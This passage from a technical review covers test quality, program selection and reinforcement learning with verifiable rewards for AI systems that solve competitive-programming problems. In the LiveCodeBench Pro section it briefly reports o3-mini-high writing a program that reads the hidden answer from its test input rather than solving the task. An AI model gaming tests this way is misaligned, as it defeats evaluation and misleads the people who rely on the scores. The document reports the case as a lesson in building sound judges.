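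Wang and colleagues then counted the problems whose tests accepted at least a given share of correct programs and rejected at least the same share of wrong ones. With about 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as CodeContests. Even a version with 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, had over 80% more such problems, so the number of tests is evidently a poor guide to their quality.

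HardTests, a dataset built at about the same time, has 26,600 problems. The GPT-4o fees for making its tests averaged 23 cents per problem. GPT-4o writes a few small inputs directly, then writes generators for larger ones. If the answers fall into categories such as YES and NO, it writes a separate generator for each category. This avoids the trouble with Backspace, where random strings nearly always give the answer NO. GPT-4o also describes several flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would make them fail. The expected outputs come from human solutions, two of which must agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

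HardTests helped most where the older CodeContests tests were weakest. On problems at level 4 and above, the share of the small Qwen model's passing programs that were wrong fell from 89% with the CodeContests tests to 44% with HardTests, and GPT-4o's fell from 42% to 18%. For human programs, the average share barely fell, from 22% to 21%. The tests from TACO, an older dataset whose inputs came straight from a language model, did slightly better on human programs at 19%, but they also rejected 19% of the correct ones, compared with 7% for HardTests. He and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both report that models learned more when trained on the better tests.

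### Comparing the repairs

Two later papers compared these datasets. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ran 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, on 7,538 problems. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 problems, but first removed illegal tests from every dataset. Both papers measured actual false positive rates, unlike Li and colleagues' audit. The table shows *CodeHacker*'s figures for the 1,000 problems that need no special checker.

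| Tests | Zhou and colleagues: wrong accepted | Correct rejected | Shi and colleagues: wrong accepted | Correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 16.3% | 3.5% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 20.8% | 1.7% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | – | – |
| CodeContests+ with added hacks | – | – | 3.7% | 4.1% |

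CodeContests accepts fewer wrong programs than CodeContests+ in the first study, but the most of any test set in the second. The illegal tests probably explain this apparent disagreement. A wrong program may fail an illegal test for reasons unrelated to its mistake, yet it still counts as caught. Shi and colleagues call this a masking effect. CodeContests looks strict in the first study largely because it also rejects nearly half of all correct programs. The studies used different problems and programs, so the table is not an exact before-and-after comparison.

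The multiplier (1 − *n*)/*f* combines both kinds of error. For the four older sets of tests, it is between 6 and 8 with Zhou and colleagues' figures and between 4 and 7 with Shi and colleagues'. Passing one of these sets therefore multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only about four to eight, whereas tests with no false negatives and a 1% false positive rate would multiply them by 100. The newest tests in the two studies reach about 23 and 26, respectively.

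Zhou and colleagues achieved this mainly by testing the helper programs. Their system has a language model write three validators for each problem, tries them on 10 legal inputs and 30 almost legal ones, and keeps the best. It chooses checkers in a similar way. On a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, the tests accepted 1.3% of wrong AI-written programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. The team could not run the older methods on these problems because those methods' test-generation code was not public.

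Shi and colleagues automated hacking instead. Hort and Moonen's Codehacks (2025), as Shi and colleagues describe it, is an earlier dataset of hacks by people on Codeforces. The site's public interface does not provide the attacked programs, so Hort and Moonen had to match hacks to programs afterwards by checking which programs failed on them.

In CodeHacker, an AI agent reads a particular submission, runs small experiments on it to confirm a suspected mistake, and writes a generator for an input meant to break it. An attack counts as successful under the same conditions as a hack on Codeforces. The best model tried, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of its targets, but only 24% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

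Adding these hacks to CodeContests+ cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 14.3% to 3.7%. But the agent had targeted wrong programs that the earlier tests missed, so the new tests may catch fewer of the mistakes that nobody has targeted.

When Shi and colleagues rescored AI models with the stricter tests, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 83.3% to 81.6%, so about 2% of its passes had been wrong. Qwen3-32B, without reasoning, went from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its passes had been wrong. This pattern fits the formula, since weak tests do less harm when most programs are correct. But weak tests can still change a ranking. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored just above GPT-5 Mini on the old tests and just below it on the new ones.

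All these methods need at least one trusted solution to supply the expected outputs. Newly invented problems may not have one, in which case a team can have several AI-written solutions vote on each output. *X-Coder* (2026) tested this on 500 problems with known answers, keeping 20 tests for each. With eight solutions voting, the winning output was wrong 5.27% of the time. A single wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct program. If the errors were independent, only about a third of problems would have 20 correct expected outputs. The errors probably cluster on hard problems, which would leave more of the easy problems with fully correct tests.

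### Benchmarks with stronger tests

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, needs fewer problems than a training set, so its makers can put more work into each one or choose only contests with good tests. *OJBench* (2025) shows why thorough testing matters, since every model it evaluated scored lower as the number of tests per problem rose.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes 584 problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, olympiads and similar contests, and relies on the work of their official setters. Expert testers look for gaps in the tests before each contest, and on Codeforces "hackers" find more by trying to break other people's programs.

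*AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiveCodeBench Pro sent its programs to Codeforces's own judge, which let it use the full tests without copying them. But Codeforces forbids automated programs on its judging pages and limits how often a user can submit, which makes large experiments difficult. The Inspect Evals version, *LiveCodeBench-Pro*, avoids these restrictions by running hidden tests on a local judge.

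The benchmark's original scores are out of date. In June 2025, the best model had a rating of 2116 and solved none of the hard problems. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that collects published scores, lists a rating of 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026.

A program that Zheng and colleagues examined shows another way a copy of the judge can go wrong. In an interactive problem, the contestant's program sends queries to a program on the judge's side, which answers them. Here the task was to work out a hidden expression. When someone hacks such a problem, the test file has to include the hidden expression so that the judge's program can answer. OpenAI's o3-mini-high wrote a program that searched its own input for the expression and printed it if it was there. On the real judge, the input would not contain the expression, and the program would fall back on a fixed guess. A careless copy that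 fed the test file straight to the contestant's program would accept the wrong program.

Some olympiads publish their tests, so researchers don't have to copy tests or submit programs to an online judge. *LiveOIBench* (Zou, 2025) collects 403 problems from 14 olympiads, with an average of 60 official tests each that anyone can run.

AetherCode also draws on leading contests, but most of them do not release their tests, so it had to create its own. It collected more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems, with at least 5 correct and 20 incorrect ones per problem. The first tests came from the generator and validator agents of CodeContests+, with people checking the validators. These tests accepted every correct solution and rejected 89.9% of the wrong ones. Then 67 experienced contestants wrote more tests by hand to break the remaining wrong solutions, until none passed. The false positive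 rate on the collected solutions is therefore zero, but a new model's wrong program may still pass if its mistake does not appear in those solutions.

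## Choosing among candidate programs with sample tests and judge feedback

Researchers who score a model on old contest problems can use any tests they collect or write, but a system competing in a contest can run its programs only on the few sample tests in the problem statement. It learns about the hidden tests only by submitting, which the rules limit or penalise. A system that writes a million programs for one problem therefore has to choose which few to submit.

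### How AlphaCode picked ten programs out of a million

AlphaCode's language model wrote up to a million candidate programs per problem. A model that gets the same prompt every time tends to repeat itself, so Li and colleagues varied the prompts, asking for half the programs in Python and half in C++ and adding random difficulty ratings and topic labels such as "greedy". They also set the model's temperature fairly high, which made its choices more random.

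AlphaCode then ran every candidate on the sample tests and discarded those that gave a wrong answer. With the largest model, an average of 0.73% of candidates passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. On about 8% of the problems no candidate passed, while on many others tens of thousands did.

A survivor can still be wrong, like the hurried contestant's program for Backspace, which gets all four sample pairs right. Many survivors also behave identically although their code differs, and submitting two identically behaving programs wastes a submission. So the team trained a second model to write new test inputs from a problem statement. Nobody knows the right outputs for these inputs, but AlphaCode doesn't need them. It runs all the survivors on the new inputs and groups programs that give the same outputs into clusters. For Backspace, the pair "ab" and "a" would separate the hurried contestant's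 program from the correct ones. Even an input that breaks the problem's rules can help if it makes programs disagree.

AlphaCode submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on up to ten. This order worked best in tests. Li and colleagues suggest this is because correct programs tend to behave alike and so form large clusters, while programs can be wrong in many different ways. But clustering can't easily detect slow programs. The grid program for Backspace gives the same answers as the fast one, so the two would share a cluster unless a new input were long enough to make the grid program time out.

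Filtering by sample tests is not enough. Suppose 10 of a million candidate programs are correct, and 10,000 pass the sample tests, including all 10 correct ones. Filtering raises the share of correct programs from 0.001% to 0.1%, but ten random picks from those that pass would still include a correct program only about 1% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01).

Suppose instead that nine common mistakes each produce 1,000 of the surviving programs, and that the other 990 wrong programs all behave differently. The ten correct programs then form the tenth-largest cluster, so AlphaCode solves the problem with its last submission. If eleven of the wrong programs shared a tenth mistake, the correct cluster would rank eleventh, and AlphaCode would fail because it would run out of submissions before reaching it.

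### What filtering and clustering each contributed

Li and colleagues measure the whole process with *n*@*k*, the percentage of problems a system solves when it writes *k* programs per problem and may submit *n* of them. The system must choose which to submit using only what a contestant would have, which includes the sample tests but not the hidden ones. Their main measure is 10@*k*. If the system may submit all *k* programs, the measure becomes pass@*k*, the score a perfect selection method would achieve.

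Without filtering, extra candidates don't help, because ten random picks from a million programs are no better than ten from a thousand. The table shows 10@*k* for the largest model on the 117 development problems.

| Candidates per problem | Filtering, then random picks | Filtering, then clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

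At 100,000 candidates, clustering helped as much as generating ten times as many programs. A smaller model with about a billion parameters gained more from clustering at a million candidates, where its solve rate rose from 24.2% to 28.4%.

The gain from clustering at 1,000 candidates is doubtful. The smaller model did slightly worse with clustering, and on a separate set of 165 problems the largest model gained less than a point. That makes sense, because fewer than 1% of programs pass the sample tests, so a typical problem has fewer than ten left and AlphaCode can submit them all.

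Even with both steps, AlphaCode's selection was far from perfect. On Codeforces, it averaged 2.4 submissions per solved problem, with a limit of ten submissions per problem. When the team lifted that limit, its average rank improved from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, but it averaged 28.8 submissions per solved problem. Some correct programs had evidently passed the filter but were not among the first ten submitted.

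### Would AlphaCode have failed without sample tests?

In *A short comment on AlphaCode*, Davis (2022) called the system astonishing but argued that its success depended completely on the sample tests. Davis estimated that AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100 without them, while human contestants could usually manage with a little more work.

A table in Li and colleagues' paper helps to check this. It reprints results for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on the APPS problems, and compares submitting one random program with submitting one chosen from 1,000 with the help of the sample tests.

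| APPS difficulty | One random program | One filtered program | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 5.5 times |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 19 times |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | About 150 times |

So a factor of 100 is about right for hard problems with a single submission. It is too high for easy problems, where unfiltered programs already succeed fairly often. It also falls when more submissions are allowed. With five submissions, filtering improved Codex's result on competition problems by a factor of about 34, and AlphaCode was allowed ten submissions. These ratios are rough, because the 0.02% figure is heavily rounded and many wrong programs pass the APPS tests.

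Davis also expected the number of candidates needed to grow exponentially with program length. AlphaCode needed a million candidates to solve about a third of problems with 20-line solutions, so a 200-line program might need 10⁶⁰. The reasoning seems to be that a model would have to get ten 20-line stretches right, each needing a million candidates, and (10⁶)¹⁰ is 10⁶⁰. Davis added that only an experiment could settle it.

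By the same arithmetic, a better model would need far fewer attempts. If it got each 20-line stretch right half the time, it would get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor to AlphaCode built on the company's Gemini model. Like AlphaCode, it wrote up to a million candidates, and about 5% of its candidates passed the sample tests. It kept the ten largest clusters of these programs, and another model, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, picked one program from each. AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 recent Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 candidates to match AlphaCode's results with a million. Google DeepMind still acknowledged that the system "relies heavily on being able to filter out obviously bad code samples".

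By 2026 this reliance had largely disappeared. Ficek and colleagues report that Nano-CC, a fairly small Nvidia model, solves 51.0% of the ICPC 2025 problems with a single unfiltered program. Even a perfect filter couldn't double that rate, let alone multiply it by 100. The problem statement given to the model still includes the sample tests, so this result doesn't show how well it would do without them.

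*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) improves a model's answers to a problem without using any tests for that problem. One copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, reads the target problem and generates related practice problems, each with a reference program and test inputs. Running the program on those inputs produces the expected outputs. A second copy tries to solve the practice problems, and training rewards it for passing their tests. The first copy gets the highest reward for problems that the second solves about half the time.

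In one target problem, the solver is given a list of numbers and must find, for each number, the largest divisor it shares with at least *K* − 1 others in the list. In a practice problem, the solver must find only the largest number that divides at least *K* members of the list, which is a step towards the full solution.

Without tests for the target problems, the method raised the share of correct programs among eight submissions by 35 percentage points. The researchers chose problems the model already solved occasionally but less than 70% of the time, and the method did not help when the model almost never found a correct answer. It also depends on running code, so the model makes its own tests to replace those that come with the problem.

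### From a hand-built procedure to self-checking

Davis also pointed out that people had written AlphaCode's filtering and selection code by hand, with little or no machine learning. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a similar hand-built procedure with a model that learned to check its own work.

OpenAI used a hand-built procedure to choose among programs written by o1-ioi, its entry at the 2024 IOI. Because the olympiad awards points by subtask, OpenAI gave the model each subtask as a separate problem and had it write 10,000 programs for each. The model also wrote generators for 256 random test inputs and several validators to check them, and the system kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. It then clustered programs that gave the same outputs on all the inputs, as in AlphaCode.

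The system then ranked the clusters by a learned estimate of quality, with deductions for failed sample tests, errors on the generated inputs and earlier submissions from the same cluster. The team set the size of these deductions by simulating submissions on problems from previous olympiads.

The system submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. Once a program had earned full marks on a subtask, the system could treat its outputs on inputs of that kind as correct, so a single verdict from the judge supplied many new tests with answers. Before trying a larger subtask that contained the solved one, the system discarded every program whose outputs differed from those answers.

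| System at IOI 2024 | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random picks | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, hand-built selection | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360 points, so o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal but could not identify them. Submitting 10,000 programs per problem would have scored 206 points more than picking programs at random, and o1-ioi's elaborate selection procedure gained only 57 of those points.

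On Codeforces problems, the simplest part of the procedure, rejecting programs that failed the sample tests, produced most of the improvement. It raised o1-ioi's estimated rating from 1807 to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214.

OpenAI's next model, o3, reached a rating of 2724 on Codeforces without a hand-built procedure. The team later tested it on the IOI problems. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. This crude rule was enough because o3 did much of the checking while writing each program.

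When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a simple brute-force version and compared the two programs' outputs. In one example OpenAI published, it ran both programs on random strings of one to four letters, using only *a* and *b*, and looked for differences. Problem setters stress-test their reference solutions in the same way. According to OpenAI, the strategy emerged from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, and nobody designed it for o3.

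The comparison can't show how much self-checking helped. o3 had far more training than o1-ioi, and the version tested on the IOI had also learned from more recent data, so it probably wrote better programs even before checking them. Self-checking can also miss a mistake that both programs share, as stress testing did in Codeforces Round 1048.

### Feeding the judge's scores back to the model

GenCorrect, the method Ficek and colleagues used at Nvidia, makes more use of the judge's feedback. It divides the 50 submissions the IOI allows per problem into five rounds of ten, and the model receives the scores from each round before it writes the next set of programs.

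In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs. The system discards those that don't compile or are obviously incomplete, and then looks for ten that differ as much as possible. It starts with the program that scores best on a simple checklist, such as whether it compiles and has the usual parts of a C++ program. At each further step it adds the program least like any already chosen. In symbols, if *C* is the set already chosen and sim(*c*, *z*) measures how similar programs *c* and *z* are, the next choice is the *c* that maximises

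min over *z* in *C* of (1 − sim(*c*, *z*)).

The system then groups every other program with the chosen program it most resembles and submits the best program in each group according to the checklist. GenCorrect compares the text of the code, so it needs no test inputs, unlike AlphaCode, which grouped programs by their outputs.

The judge scores each subtask, and the system records the best score so far for each one. In the next round, the model receives these scores along with several earlier programs, chosen to preserve working solutions and help with the remaining subtasks. The model is instructed to concentrate on one subtask that still lacks full marks. It may borrow ideas from the earlier programs or start from scratch.

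Subtask scores can help a model diagnose a failure. Suppose an IOI version of Backspace gave 20 points for short strings and 80 for long ones. A score of 20 would suggest that the program's logic is right but too slow. A judge that reported only pass or fail would give this program the same verdict as a completely wrong one.

Ficek and colleagues tested GenCorrect with Nano-CC and a much larger model, Ultra-CC. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

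| | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 score after one round | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| IOI 2025 score after five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |
| IOI 2025 score from submitting 200 programs, no feedback | 461 | 505 |
| ICPC 2025 problems solved after one round | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| ICPC 2025 problems solved at the plateau | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Ultra-CC passed the IOI 2025 gold threshold of 438.3 after three rounds, and Nano-CC passed it after four. After one round, with only ten programs chosen from 200, Nano-CC scored about 100 points lower than when it could submit all 200, and Ultra-CC scored about 160 lower. By the fifth round, 50 submissions with feedback did about as well as 200 without it. Feedback may not explain all of the improvement, because five rounds also gave the system up to 1,000 programs to choose from.

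Feedback helped much less on the ICPC problems. Ultra-CC stopped improving after the second round and Nano-CC levelled off after the third. Ficek and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts give the model too little information. Scoring probably matters too. Different programs can earn the points for different subtasks at the IOI, so partial improvements add up, whereas an ICPC program earns nothing until it passes every test. The remaining two or three problems may also have been too hard for these models.

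During the live run at IOI 2026, the team changed the last round. Ultra-CC wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and the system chose among them by running them on 100 generated inputs, which is closer to o1-ioi's approach. The score was within the range of the standard version's five runs on the same problems, so one live run isn't enough to tell whether the change helped.

### The limit that false positives place on repeated sampling

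A contest system can stop once the official judge accepts a program. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that have only imperfect tests and keep writing programs until one passes. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *p* be the chance that a program is correct and *s* the chance that it passes the tests, and suppose that correct programs always pass. If a system writes *N* programs and submits one at random from those that pass, it succeeds with probability

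(*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

By Bayes' theorem, the first factor, *p*/*s*, is the share of passing programs that are correct, and it does not depend on *N*. The second factor, the chance that at least one program passes, approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the success rate approaches *p*/*s* but cannot exceed it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also finds that the shortfall depends on both the verifier's errors and how well the model's attempts cover the correct answers.

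In the earlier illustration, *p* was 0.001% and *s* was 1%, so the ceiling for one random pick is 0.1%. The system gets within 1% of that ceiling after 500 programs, and writing a million would barely improve the odds.

AlphaCode still benefited from a million candidates for two reasons. First, *s* can be so small on harder problems that it takes hundreds of thousands of attempts to get one program that passes the sample tests. Second, AlphaCode did not choose at random among the programs that passed, so it was not bound by the ceiling *p*/*s*, which applies only to a system that can't distinguish between them. A million candidates would contain ten correct programs, enough to form a cluster, while 500 would usually contain none.

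Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. They used the original tests to select programs and much larger sets of tests to check whether those programs were correct. A program that passed the original tests was more likely to be wrong if it came from a weaker model. For some weaker models, a program that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many attempts they made. Wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse than correct ones at following style instructions, such as how to name variables.

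If mistakes do serious harm, more attempts can make the outcome worse. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on HumanEval. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results for each attempt.

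| Attempt | Share of unfinished tasks that are hard | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 38% |

Most easy tasks are finished after one attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where wrong programs are common. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. For some models, the best number was much higher when wrong programs did little harm.

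Iyengar reports the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, whereas Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar's results therefore need not contradict the finding about weaker models, even though the HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

A stronger model's wrong programs can be more likely to pass the tests, even though a smaller share of its passing programs are wrong. Suppose a strong model is correct 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. Then about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is correct 10% of the time and the tests accept only 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, presumably because its wrong programs are nearly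 right. Tests that are strict enough for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

Iyengar also ran 80,403 programs by three older models on CodeContests problems, using the sample tests for selection and all the tests to decide which programs were correct. On most problems the sample tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. The share was again higher for stronger models.

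The limit matters less in contests because submitting a wrong program that passes the sample tests does little harm. It only adds some penalty time at the ICPC or uses one of the 50 attempts at the IOI. The system can then try another program, and the official judge's much better tests decide the result.

Without such a judge, a system can raise the limit on its accuracy by writing more tests of its own. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) reports experiments in which models wrote both programs and tests over several rounds. In several settings, accuracy was still improving after ten rounds. But every program has to run on every set of tests, so doubling the number of rounds quadruples the number of runs. Choosing among the programs soon took more computing than writing them, even with 64 processor cores running the tests in parallel.

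## Using test results as a training reward

In a contest, a system uses verdicts to choose among programs its model can already write, but the same verdicts can also be used to train the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), most open reasoning models now depend on this method.

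### One training step

Ficek and colleagues used RLVR on Nano-CC, the smaller of Nvidia's two contest models. They started with about 4,000 old contest problems with reliable tests, meaning that known correct programs got the expected score and known wrong ones failed. They removed problems whose tests took more than five minutes to run, leaving 3,219, and set aside 372 to check the model's progress.

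Each training step uses 64 problems, and Nano-CC makes 16 attempts at each, for a total of 1,024. An attempt consists of reasoning followed by a C++ program, and can be up to about 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The system compiles each program and runs it on the tests. The reward is 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

Next, the system compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other 15 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 16 pass, a passing attempt has a reward of 1 and the others average 3/15, so it scores 0.8 above them. A failing attempt has a reward of 0 and the others average 4/15, so it scores about 0.27 below them. The update then makes every token of the passing attempts a little more likely and every token of the failing ones a little less likely. These changes are proportional to the differences in reward, with a cap on how far one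 step can move the model. This method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also rescales the differences within each group, but that doesn't change which attempts become more or less likely.

Comparing each attempt with the others stops easy problems from dominating training. When the model nearly always solves a problem, a pass is barely above average, so it changes the model little. If only one of 16 attempts passes, it scores 1 above the average of the other 15, and each failure scores 0.07 below the average of the rest. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

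So a problem teaches the model something only when its group is mixed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − *p*¹⁶ − (1 − *p*)¹⁶.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |

If the model had a 1% success rate on all 64 problems in a step and made 16 attempts at each, it would learn from only nine or ten of them. AlphaCode could use a program that turned up once in 100,000 attempts because it wrote a million, but such a program would almost never turn up in 16. RLVR therefore works best on problems that the model already solves occasionally.

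In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe training an Nvidia model on about 3,500 hard problems. To select them, they discarded every problem that a strong model solved in all eight attempts. Each training step ran 2,048 programs in about seven minutes, which is faster than any team of human reviewers could mark them. The runs used 384 processor cores, or roughly 80 seconds of processor time per program.

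### How much reinforcement learning added

Nano-CC had already learned a great deal before this stage through supervised fine-tuning. Ficek and colleagues had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions, including its reasoning, and trained Nano-CC to imitate them token by token. The table shows single-attempt results, measured as the share of available points at IOI 2025 and the share of problems solved at ICPC 2025 and on LiveCodeBench Pro.

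| | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |

Imitation raised the IOI score by 25 points, and reinforcement learning added another 1.8. Without imitation, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 21.7% to only 24.9%. Rewards from tests alone can evidently improve a model, but here they helped far less than imitating a teacher.

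Ficek and colleagues suggest two reasons for the small gain. The model learns only from groups with both passing and failing attempts, and a single reward after 255,000 tokens doesn't indicate which part of the reasoning was good. A worked solution, by contrast, gives the model a target for every token.

The run was also short. The team kept the version from step 39, by which time training had drawn 39 × 64 = 2,496 problems, less than one pass through the training set. The model made about 40,000 attempts at these problems, whereas it had earlier gone through 1.2 million worked solutions three times. The experiment shows what a brief round of reinforcement learning adds after heavy imitation, and a longer one might have added more.

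Ultra-CC, the larger model that outscored every human on the IOI 2026 problems, had no reinforcement learning on contest problems at this stage, because the team could not afford it for a model of that size. Replacing its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a better one, GLM-5.2, raised Ultra-CC's single-attempt score on IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4%, a much larger gain than Nano-CC got from reinforcement learning.

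### Where the teacher's skill came from

These results suggest that practising against a judge does not fully explain how AI mastered contests. Nano-CC got most of its skill by imitating another model's reasoning, which it could have done without running any tests.

But the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, probably learned partly through RLVR, since most open reasoning models do, though Ficek and colleagues don't describe its training. If so, Nano-CC inherited the benefits. Ultra-CC has a more direct link to RLVR. It started from a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that the company calls its RLVR teacher and had already used to pass reasoning skills on to its general-purpose model. Through reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o3 also learned to test its own programs.

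So verified rewards probably account for more than 1.8 points of Nano-CC's skill, but these figures aren't enough to work out how much more. That would require a comparison with a teacher that had never trained on verified rewards.

Tests can also improve imitation by filtering the examples a student model trains on. Yang and colleagues collected worked solutions to about 165,000 contest problems from a teacher model, GPT-OSS-120B. When a problem had tests, they kept only reasoning that led to a correct program. For the other problems, they generally kept the longer reasoning, assuming it was more thorough. Length is a poor substitute for a test because long reasoning can still be wrong.

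The HardTests paper measured the effect of such a filter by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on its own solutions. It used 4,989 problems for which the model had written at least one program that passed the HardTests tests and at least one that failed. Three copies of the model were trained on one solution per problem. The first copy got passing solutions, the second got failing ones, and the third got solutions chosen at random. The table shows how the copies did on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems.

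| Training solutions | Solved with one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing | 36.0% | 60.0% |

Training on passing solutions worked best of the three, but even that lowered the model's score when it had a single attempt. Training on random solutions lowered that score more than training on failing ones, which makes little sense unless differences of about a percentage point are noise. With 105 problems, one problem is worth almost a percentage point.

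### When the tests make random mistakes

So far the tests have been right. Suppose instead that they accept a share *f* of wrong programs and reject a share *g* of correct ones, and that a model's attempt is correct with probability *p*. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − *g*, and a wrong one earns it with probability *f*. The expected reward is

*p*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*.

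The first term, *f*, is the same for every attempt, so it cancels out when GRPO compares the attempts in a group. The factor 1 − *f* − *g* is the difference in expected reward between a correct program and a wrong one. If the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 20% of correct ones, the difference is 0.7, or 70% of what perfect tests would give. If the two rates add up to 100%, correct and wrong programs are equally likely to pass, and if they add up to more, training favours wrong programs.

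Zhou and colleagues measured rates of 7.7% and 46.3% for the CodeContests tests, which would make the factor 0.46. Training would be slower but would still move in the right direction on average.

This reasoning requires errors to be random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the program is correct. A wrong program that passes by chance once will usually fail the next time, so the mistakes average out, but they still waste effort. If the tests accept 10% of wrong programs at random, there is an 81% chance that some programs in a group of 16 wrong ones will pass while others fail, and the model then learns from a difference that is due to chance.

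Experiments summarised by Gupta and Joshi mostly agree with the formula. Lv and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems. It reached 75.9% accuracy with correct rewards and 72.0% when they reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, but it learned nothing when they reversed half. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at only 30%, which the formula does not predict. False positives may also do more harm than the formula allows. Rad and colleagues trained models to write code, and the score with correct rewards was 20.8. With the factor fixed at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

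If researchers know the error rates, they can try to undo the damage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces each reward *r* with

(*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *g*).

With *f* at 10% and *g* at 20%, a pass earns a reward of about 1.29 and a fail about −0.14. A correct program then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong program averages 0, just as with perfect tests. When errors are common, however, the denominator becomes small, so individual rewards become large and erratic.

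The forward correction needs only *g*, the share of correct programs that the tests reject. It gives a reward of *g* for a pass and *g* − 1 for a fail, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct programs then average 0 and wrong ones −0.7. Training therefore penalizes wrong programs and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones, so the correct ones become relatively more likely.

Using either correction with GRPO poses a problem because the method subtracts the group's average and rescales the result, which cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore put their corrected values directly into the update.

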